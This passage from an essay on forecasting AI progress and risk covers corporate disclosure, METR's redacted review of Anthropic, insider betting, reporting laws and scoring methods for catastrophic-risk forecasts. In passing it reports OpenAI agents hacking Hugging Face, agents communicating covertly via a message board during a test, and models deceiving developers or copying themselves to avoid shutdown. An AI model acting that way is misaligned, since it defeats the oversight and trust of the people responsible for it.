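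Pachocki acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but thinks the need for shared safety measures outweighs this. Rivals learned that pretraining still produces gains, which may affect where they spend their money, but not what OpenAI changed in early 2026. The impressive numbers also made publishing easier. A company whose loss had stopped falling would have had less reason to publish, so forecasters who rely on voluntary disclosure will tend to hear more about progress than about stalls.

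### Anthropic shows its evidence to METR

Earlier that month, Anthropic had let out a different kind of information. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw data on pretraining, computing power and internal models' test scores, as well as Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use the company's models for free for the work.

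METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this information could speed up other AI developers.

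The remaining evidence supports a wide range of answers. The central estimate on Anthropic's index is 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. A milestone four years away at the old pace would take about two years at 1.9 times that pace, nearly three at 1.4, and more than three and a half at 1.1. METR's staff, unlike its readers, could use the internal data to help choose between these figures.

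As with Ana's and Ben's matching forecasts, METR's estimate should make a forecaster who had already reached a similar figure more confident only if it rests on different evidence. METR made this easier to judge by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows that much of METR's case rests on evidence readers haven't seen, so those who had reached a similar figure should become considerably more confident. The increase should be smaller than it would otherwise be, because METR warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

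METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic had written in private with what it had told the public. The public version of the company's August risk report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. "Less than two" therefore accurately described Anthropic's best guess, but a forecaster who read only the public version would have been too confident that the speed-up was below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models in mid-July were low, but thought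 it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked for the full report, and Anthropic refused on 4 December. Its head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), accepted in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a reason for keeping material from competitors did not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

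Byrne's request exposes an ambiguity in Anthropic's explanation. Information that would speed up other developers is commercially valuable, and spreading it might also make AI development more dangerous. Both are reasons not to publish it, and outsiders can't tell how much each one counted. Both would be much weaker reasons not to share it with a committee that could keep a secret.

OpenAI published its pretraining scores 17 days after METR's report. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, who has no inside information but strongly suspects that the unredacted report contains the same kind of scores for Anthropic's models. If he is right, Anthropic withheld a measure that OpenAI chose to publish. Mowshowitz has called on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs, and thinks the trend within each company would be useful even if nobody could compare scores between companies.

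Anyone can refit OpenAI's 13 numbers and argue about them, but the numbers cover only one part of one company's work. METR's staff weighed many kinds of evidence, including some that might have pointed the other way, but the public has to take their judgement largely on trust.

### A warning without the method

Anthropic and OpenAI had a stronger reason to withhold details of a security problem. On 5 December, they announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms.

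Anthropic and OpenAI published what defenders needed to act: the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, the US government's newer post-quantum standards don't share them, and both companies are moving their own systems to those standards by mid-2027 instead of several years later. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that the companies have restricted access to the research. *OpenAI与Anthropic就密码学领域最新进展发表联合声明* (吕, 2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that they have also withheld the methods and the date of the discoveries.

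Here the distinction between a number and the reasons behind it favours secrecy, because defenders can switch standards without knowing how an attack works, while an attacker needs the details. The public can't check the claim, but Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, as The Record reported in December 2026. The companies' rush to switch is also evidence, since switching is expensive and they would gain little by pretending.

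Bitcoin's price fell sharply on the news. Anyone at either company who already knew about the weaknesses could have made money by betting on that fall. The date of discovery is secret, so outsiders don't know how long insiders had this chance.

### Employees who bet

Some AI company staff have allegedly used inside information to place bets. In February 2026, it became public that OpenAI had dismissed an employee over prediction-market trades. Around the same time, the data firm Unusual Whales searched Polymarket's public transaction records for suspicious bets on OpenAI events, such as large, well-timed bets from new accounts. It flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts, on the launch dates of products such as GPT-5 and OpenAI's web browser and on whether Sam Altman would remain chief executive. A new account with a winning bet may belong to an insider, an insider's friend or someone lucky, so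 the flagged bets are suspicious but don't prove insider trading.

In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with using confidential company data to bet on Google's rankings of popular searches. The charges did not involve AI risk, and according to public reports, neither did the OpenAI employee's bets. These bets were about launches, personnel and rankings, which companies announce anyway. The information behind them resembles the foreknowledge in Hirshleifer's corn example, because the public would have gained almost nothing from learning a browser's launch date two days sooner.

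Prices on such questions could still be useful if the contracts covered something important, such as whether a company will report a serious loss of control over a model. Few insiders could bet on that, because markets mostly list popular questions that resolve soon.

### Should insiders be allowed to trade?

Robin Hanson, the economist who devised the market scoring rule, has long argued that if the purpose of a prediction market is an accurate price, insiders should be allowed to trade because they know the most. Stock markets also exist to raise money for companies, so a ban that reassures ordinary investors may be worth some loss of accuracy. The case for a ban is weaker in a market run mainly to produce a probability.

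Insiders can make trading more expensive for everyone else. Suppose one trader in five is an insider who knows the answer, and the rest buy or sell at random. A dealer who starts at 50% should raise her estimate to 60% when somebody wants to buy and lower it to 40% when somebody wants to sell. To avoid losing money, she has to charge 60 cents and pay 40. Ben, whose signal gives him a probability of 75%, now expects to make 15 cents a contract instead of 25, and someone whose research leads to 58% has no reason to trade. The price then includes the insiders' information but misses some of what outsiders would have found. A sponsor's subsidy, as in Hanson's scoring rule, can make up for this.

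Another objection is that the information belongs to the employer. An employee who trades on a launch date moves the price, which can reveal the date to competitors, and companies that can't keep secrets may tell their own staff less. Hanson's side can answer that employers can already rely on contracts and dismiss people, as OpenAI did, so the law need not treat the trade itself as an offence. But a company that wants to hide a danger will use the same contracts, and will enforce them most eagerly against the trades the public would most want to see.

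The worst problem is that a trader may cause the event she bets on. The temptation is greatest for unlikely events, because their contracts are cheap. At 5 cents a contract, a $1,000 bet pays $20,000 if an accident happens, ignoring any rise in the price as she buys. At 50 cents, the same bet would pay only $2,000. Polymarket bans betting by people who can shape the outcome, which solves part of this problem. But at an AI company, the people who know most about a danger are often the ones responsible for preventing it, so the ban also excludes the best-informed traders. Even an honest safety researcher who plans to bet has a reason to keep quiet about a danger until she has finished buying.

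US law currently falls between Hanson's position and a full ban. A 2011 rule from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal derivatives regulator, forbids trading on important confidential information in breach of a duty, or on information obtained by fraud. It doesn't forbid all trading on inside knowledge, since commodity markets have always let a grain company trade on what it knows about its own inventory. An employee who bets on her employer's secrets without permission would probably break the rule. An AI company could in principle give its staff permission, although the exchange might still bar them from trading. Federal employees face a separate ban on using government information they learned at work, which would cover officials who heard about the cryptographic weaknesses early.

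### What companies have to disclose

Three sets of rules now require or encourage AI companies to tell governments what they know. METR's *Notes* list a guide for company staff that covers all three, along with an Illinois law, SB 315.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, but a way to meet duties under the AI Act that the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026 |
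| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | The state's emergency services office | The state | The EU's AI Office |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Staff whose job is to deal with serious safety risks | None of its own | Companies that sign promise not to retaliate, and EU whistleblower law covers breaches of the AI Act |

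SB 53 comes closest to covering the information that forecasters lack. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including unreleased ones. They must also publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model. They may remove trade secrets from these documents but must describe the kind of information they removed and why, much as METR did with its table.

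Most of the information reported under these rules goes to officials. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and plans to publish only anonymised summaries, and the EU's AI Office receives companies' detailed risk reports in confidence. A forecaster may therefore learn how many incidents happened but not which companies had them or how close they came to disaster.

SB 53's definitions also leave room for judgement. The law covers a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and the Hugging Face incident is not known to have hurt anyone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents were in a test when they began communicating through the message board. Whether a case like this must be reported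 depends on the test's purpose and how the company rates the risk, and the company knows most about both.

Whistleblower protection in SB 53 is similarly narrow. It covers employees in safety roles who report to California's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. An employee who knows only that pretraining loss has started to fall seven times faster probably doesn't qualify, even though that fact would change many forecasts. SB 53 also doesn't protect her if she gives that information to a journalist or a forecaster, or trades on it.

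## Can anyone be paid for a warning that may never be scored?

Tournaments and markets give a forecaster little reason to publish a warning when she learns something that makes a catastrophe look more likely, because they pay only once the outcome is known. For the worst outcomes that may take decades, and if humanity went extinct, nobody could pay her.

### Betting on the end of the world

A contract that pays one dollar if humanity goes extinct by 2100 is worth nothing to a buyer, however likely she thinks extinction is, because she can't collect if it happens. The seller keeps her money in every future in which either of them is alive. Sellers will therefore push the price towards zero, and anyone who treated the price as a probability would conclude that extinction is almost impossible.

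Tournaments have the same problem. An organiser can score a question about human extinction only if people survive. The outcome is then 0 and the Brier score is the square of the forecast, so forecasters get the best score by reporting 0%, whatever they believe.

Ana could take her winnings first. Ben lends her $100 now, and she repays him with interest if humanity still exists in 2100. If she thinks there is a 6% chance of extinction, she should agree to repay about 6.4% more than somebody who rules out extinction would, and if she thinks the chance is 1%, about 1% more. Over 74 years, the difference between those two repayments comes to about 0.07 percentage points of interest a year. Ben's doubts about whether Ana will repay him would affect the interest rate far more, so we could learn almost nothing about extinction from it.

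A disaster that leaves survivors is easier to bet on, but long contracts tie up money. Suppose everyone agrees that there is a 10% chance of an AI accident killing a thousand people by 2036, and a savings account pays 4% a year. A dollar paid in ten years is then worth about 68 cents today. A "yes" contract, which pays a dollar if the accident happens, is worth about 7 cents, and a "no" contract, which pays a dollar if it doesn't, is worth about 61. Neither is worth buying while the yes price is between 7 and 39 cents, so the market could show 30% for years although no trader believes it. An exchange that paid interest on traders' deposits would remove most of this problem.

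Even when a question resolves on time, the Brier score barely rewards accuracy about small probabilities. Reporting 1% when the true probability is 5% worsens the expected score by 0.0016, about a sixth of the penalty for reporting 60% when the truth is 70%. The logarithmic score that Metaculus uses is better here, because the first error loses about 4.1 points on its scale and the second about 2.2. But 95% of the time the event doesn't happen, and a forecaster who said 1% scores better under either rule than one who said 5%. Over twenty independent questions of this kind, there is a 36% chance that none of the events happens and the forecaster who said 1% stays ahead throughout.

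In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) conclude that forecasting tournaments are "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risks, because feedback is slow and good proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find. They propose also scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements, since an organiser can calculate those scores straight away.

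### Predicting another group's forecast

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into a method. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into separate groups, and pays each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to look for the truth, the best way to match its median is to do the same.

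In their example, three people forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once each person expects the others to give one of these answers, nobody gains by giving a different one. But if everyone knows that at least one of the three will always do the modelling, the others can match her only by doing the modelling too. This assumes that people who work hard on the question will reach the same answer.

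Karger and colleagues tested the method on ordinary questions, such as the oil price or the temperature in New York on a date less than four weeks away. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The first competed for prizes on accuracy, the second competed to come closest to a panel of superforecasters, and the third had an equal chance of a prize whatever they forecast. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the first two groups had median scores of −0.53 and −0.52, compared with −0.34 for the third. On a second measure, which used the whole range each person gave instead of just the middle, the first group did slightly better than the second.

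So reciprocal scoring can motivate effort in place of scoring against the truth, at least on questions where the relevant data are public and most people would agree on how to use them. The second study was closer to the intended use. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters spent two weeks estimating how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams couldn't communicate, yet they ranked the policies in much the same order (a correlation of 0.83, where 1 is identical). But their agreement didn't make them accurate. Their combined forecast for deaths in 2020 was about 280,000, and the true figure was nearly 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, and the country had already reported nearly 317,000 by the end of September.

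The method also penalizes people for honestly reporting what only they know. Suppose Ana's penalty is the squared distance between her forecast and Ben's, and neither can see the other's signal. Ana's signal points to yes, so she believes 75%. Ben will forecast 75% if his signal agrees with hers, which has a 62.5% chance, and 25% if it doesn't. His forecast is 56% on average, so Ana does best by reporting 56% instead of the 75% she believes.

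She would do better still by telling Ben about her signal. He would then forecast 90% or 50%, with an expected value of 75%, so Ana could report what she believes. The expected squared distance would also fall, from 0.059 to 0.0375. In an ordinary tournament, she would lose by informing the people she is measured against. However, the organisers here have to keep the groups apart, because friends in different groups could agree on a number and skip the work.

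Karger and colleagues recognise that a forecaster who has read an article in an uncommon language would do best to ignore it if she thinks the other team hasn't read it. They propose large teams whose members share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. This works for obscure public facts. But each person's chance of learning a secret inside an AI company might be one in a thousand, in which case the whole team would miss it 95% of the time.

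In a survey after the COVID-19 study, 12 of 19 respondents said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, but estimated that their answers differed from their beliefs by only 15% on average. This is reassuring about experienced forecasters who broadly agreed with each other. Someone who believed 20% but expected the other group to say 1% would be much more tempted to misreport.

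### Settling a market on a later forecast

A market can use the same trick by treating a later trader's forecast as the outcome. In the design of Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, traders arrive one at a time, and each replaces the current probability with their own. After each trade, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few traders get a flat fee, and everyone else's payment depends on the final forecast. If Ana moves the probability from *m* to *q* and the final forecast is *r*, she receives

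*r* × ln(*q* / *m*) + (1 − *r*) × ln((1 − *q*) / (1 − *m*)).

This is Hanson's market scoring rule with *r* in place of the outcome. If Ana moves the price from 50% to 75% and the market closes at 90%, she gains 0.30. If it closes back at 50%, she loses 0.14.

Without the flat fee, Ana could profit from misleading the final trader. The payment formula pays her more when they are both confident than when they agree on 75%, so she gains by exaggerating if the final trader believes her. But if many others trade in between, their evidence outweighs her exaggeration. Srinivasan and colleagues give a formula for how many are enough. If everyone's signal is as good as Ana's, then with 30 later traders she is guaranteed to be unable to distort the final forecast she expects by more than one percentage point. The guarantee is cautious, but a sponsor who follows it and wants 30 scored traders must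 on average pay another 30 a flat fee.

They prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, but there are others. Everyone could leave the price where it started, but then all the scored traders would earn nothing, so this is less attractive than honesty. The proof assumes that signals are independent given the truth, and that traders start from the same prior and know how to read each other's reports. These assumptions are reasonable for a panel of doctors looking at different test results, but people who disagree about AI catastrophe often start from different priors.

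*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey, is sceptical of simply settling an ordinary market on its own final price, calling the result a bubble without a fundamental value. It describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which the organisers settled this way because the replications took much longer than planned. The market predicted 75% of the replication results correctly, but its traders thought they were betting on the replications, so their accuracy isn't evidence that people will be accurate when they know they are betting on each other. The random ending and flat fees in the newer design answer part of the criticism. Srinivasan and colleagues themselves called experiments the most important next step.

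A lone dissenter earns money in this market only if she persuades other traders before it closes. Suppose the price is 1%, and Ana's evidence convinces her that the probability is 20%. She publishes the evidence but thinks there is only a 10% chance that later traders will accept it and raise the price to 20%, and that otherwise the price will stay at 1%. She should report the final price she expects, which is 2.9%. In an ordinary market, she could be paid if events proved her right, even if every other trader had ignored her.

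### Paying people to persuade each other

The main attempt to pay people for arguing about catastrophic risk is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other risks. They made forecasts for the next few years and for 2100, then explained them and debated them in teams. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, bonuses went to people who both wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

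These rules avoided some of the problems above. The bonus depended on Ana's prediction of other people's forecasts, which was separate from her own forecast, so she could state a view that few others shared and still be paid. The bonus also gave her a reason to share her best arguments, since leaving out the evidence would make her explanation less persuasive.

The organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 20%, and the median superforecaster at 9%. For human extinction by 2100, the figures were 6% and 1%. The two groups differed most, in percentage points, over AI, where the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction and the median superforecaster 0.38%.

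Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The organisers had hoped that experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill would together produce good shared predictions, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that this did not happen.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think when a bad score is unlikely to embarrass them. They note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried the others were. The difference between long-run and short-run forecasts may not be a sign of bias, since someone who expects danger only from much more capable AI should also forecast this way. And overestimating how worried the others were doesn't show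 that these participants misjudged the risk.

The same caution applies to the finding that the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. This counts against the pessimists if forecasters who predict their colleagues well are also better at predicting events. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone with a common opinion will score well on this measure. Nobody has yet shown that it identifies accurate forecasters of events decades away.

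Some of the failure may have come from the format. Participants who discussed the announcement online described hastily written notes and slow exchanges between mostly anonymous teammates. One often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the details by the time it came. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. The experts were also not typical of their fields. About 42% had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

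The forecasts may also depend on how the question is asked. When the institute put extinction questions to the public, asking for odds ("1 in ...") instead of a percentage made the answers about a million times lower. An employee of the institute thought that the tournament's participants would have been less affected because they were more used to probabilities, but the tournament didn't test this. Ordinary scoring would do little to correct such errors. If the right forecast were one in a million, saying 1% would worsen the expected Brier score by only 0.0001.

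### Looking for the cause of the disagreement

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a much smaller group. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls among 22 people whom the institute chose because they disagreed strongly. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, referred by staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), or by other effective altruists. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

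| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI beats people at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI has severe negative effects on humanity within a thousand years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

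The gap shrank by about five percentage points, and many participants attributed their changes to something other than the discussion. The remaining disagreement doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics also expected very capable AI, but they thought that the world usually changes slowly, that killing every human would be difficult even for an advanced AI, and that arguments with many steps are a poor guide to the future. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

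In both studies, the participants had good reason to share what they knew, and there is no sign that a hidden fact would have settled their disagreement. They had read much the same arguments but weighed them very differently, and paying people to share evidence can't do much about that. The result might have been different if one side had included people with private access to the leading companies' models.

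In both groups, many participants said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds about AI risk. That is sensible if peers change their minds because of new evidence. But if they are mostly watching each other, a few early converts could move the whole group, or everyone could wait for somebody else to go first. Reciprocal scoring and self-resolving markets would pay people to watch each other more.

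### Questions that resolve sooner

Another remedy is to score forecasts of earlier events that bear on the distant one. The adversarial collaboration looked for such events, which it called cruxes, among questions, most of which would resolve by 2030. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself to other computers and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said that demonstrations like this would change their views far more than theory would, and the concerned participants said they would worry less if years passed without one.

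An organiser could ask forecasters for the chance of such a finding, and for the chance of catastrophe with and without it. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 50% chance of the finding by 2030, and puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 30% if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. Her overall forecast of catastrophe is then 20%. In 2030 the organiser can score her 50% in the usual way, and everyone can see which of her two conditional forecasts applies. But the 30% and the 10% remain as hard to score as the original 20%.

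Most of the disagreement was not about the first step. Resolving one of the top cruxes would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of participants, or about 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters agreed on many of the short-run questions but disagreed strongly about the risks those questions were supposed to predict, according to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

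Events since then may be better evidence than the questions were. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the public saw something much closer to the demonstrations the sceptics had asked for in 2023, although the crux was about self-copying and avoiding shutdown. Asking the same 22 people the same questions again would show whether they meant their answers.

Conditional questions can also ask what would happen if governments or companies acted differently, and these are easy to misread. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI development takes an alarming turn. If it does, the risk of catastrophe is 30% without a government pause on development and 20% with one. If it doesn't, the risk is 2% without a pause and 1% with one. Governments pause 80% of the time if things look alarming and 5% of the time if they don't. An accurate conditional market would put the chance of catastrophe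 at about 13% if there is a pause and 2.6% if there isn't. A pause reduces the risk in both scenarios, yet the prices make pausing look five times as dangerous as not pausing, because most pauses happen when the risk is already high.

Karger and colleagues make this argument in *Reciprocal Scoring*, using mask mandates as their example. They propose asking forecasters what would happen if the policy started immediately and everything else stayed the same. Nobody can ever check the answer, because the policy will either start then or not, so the organiser has to score each forecast against another group's and accept the weaknesses of that method.

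The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that the institute will then check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have systematically different views of long-run risk. This would give a dissenter some credit for being right early if her view implies something unusual about the years before 2030. But if Ana expects AI systems to behave well until they are capable enough to take control, she would make the same short-run forecasts as the sceptics and get the same scores, and everyone else would see each quiet year as evidence against her.

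## Who saw fast AI progress coming, and under which system?

Many forecasts of what AI would be able to do by 2025 or 2026, and how much money it would make, have now come due, though nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100. The results show who saw fast progress coming, but it is much harder to tell whether the way those people worked affected their accuracy.

Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with what different groups had predicted. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

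Others have scored forecasts made under quite different arrangements. The Forecasting Research Institute has checked the near-term AI questions from its 2022 tournament, where superforecasters and experts debated in teams. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's newer project, a monthly survey of 339 experts that superforecasters and members of the public also answer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 volunteers who took an online survey around the start of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. The table gives one question from each group, one from the scenario *AI 2027* and one of Todd's own. Annualised revenue is the current rate of sales scaled up to a year.

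| Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Reasons public before the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | Will AI reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | Yes, in July 2025 | In summary |
| Survey volunteers, start of 2025 | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Only a few dozen people wrote any |
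| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion | Yes, with a scenario and code |
| Todd, August 2025 | Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Partly, in an article that March |
| Expert panel, 2025 | Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | No |

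The panel's median expert forecast a score of 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored that on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed, so the forecast was already wrong when the public first saw it. In spring 2026, the panel forecast the length of software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, starting from 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model, already close to both medians.

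### How the forecasts went wrong

Progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize for each, was about 2054. The expert panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to do so by 2040. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. AI seems to have solved one, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who saw it coming, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

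Todd blames two other mistakes for his low forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how scores rise. If a model's score doubles every six months, it takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so someone who has just watched it gain two points will be badly surprised when it gains ten.

Revenue forecasts were too low partly because the survey gave its volunteers an outdated starting figure, a problem that bears more directly on secrecy. That figure was $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the true total by the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many volunteers who explained their answers expected revenue to double or triple. Someone who expected it to triple would have forecast $14.1 billion from the old figure and $19.2 billion from the new one, which would have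 closed about a third of the gap to the outcome. Most of the error came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose almost fivefold.

### Experts against superforecasters

Superforecasters and experts answered the same questions under the same rules in the 2022 tournament, which makes their forecasts useful to compare. The experts did clearly better, though they also thought the outcomes unlikely. Across the Olympiad question and three tests of AI models' maths, knowledge and reading, experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters gave 9.7%.

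The AI experts may have expected faster progress because they knew more about AI, or because people tend to be hopeful about their own field. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the tournament's climate experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters, and less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Optimism made the experts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate, so the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The typical member of each group did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend.

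Superforecasters may since have changed their minds faster than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their rating of AI's likely importance by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, while experts raised theirs by 0.20. By then, superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability in 2028, while experts expected this in 2030 and the public in 2037.

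Superforecasters also expected AI to overtake them sooner than other groups did. In the panel's survey published in February 2026, which Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses, they expected AI to beat their score on the benchmark by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2033. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that July that AI had likely reached parity, which is a lower bar than beating them. Nate Silver had predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the top human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen had predicted one to two, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*; Cowen's prediction was much closer.

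### Where forecasters expected too much

The older record doesn't support shifting every AI forecast toward faster progress. An earlier survey asked AI experts to predict when a list of milestones would be reached, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* counts six that they put too early and six that they put too late.

Metaculus's record is also mixed. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reviewed 111 questions that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of relevant research papers. They also scored worse on these questions than on Metaculus's other numerical questions, with an average log score of 0.70 compared with 2.17 (higher is better). Some of that gap may be because AI questions are harder.

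The 421 volunteers also overestimated progress on some measures. Their median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 88% by the end of 2025, but the best score was 80.9%. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

Markets seem to have overestimated the chance of technology events, while panels underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. In *The knowability of the future*, researchers at Tel Aviv University analysed about a million resolved contracts on four platforms and found that, on average, events priced at a given probability happened about that often. But בליזובסקי (2026), in *מחקר מאוניברסיטת תל אביב*, reports that prices were consistently too high for technology events and military conflicts, and too low for elections. A likely reason that markets and panels erred in opposite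 directions is that they were answering different kinds of question. A contract usually asks whether something will happen by a deadline, so it resolves as no if a product launch slips by a week, whereas a benchmark score only has to keep rising. Technology also covers far more than AI, so these averages don't show how traders would have priced an Olympiad gold medal.

### *AI 2027* against events

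The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, AI 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the actual pace of progress with the scenario's for each numerical prediction. In February 2026 they estimated that progress overall was about 65% as fast as predicted, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75%. At those rates, developments that the scenario placed six months away would take eight or nine months.

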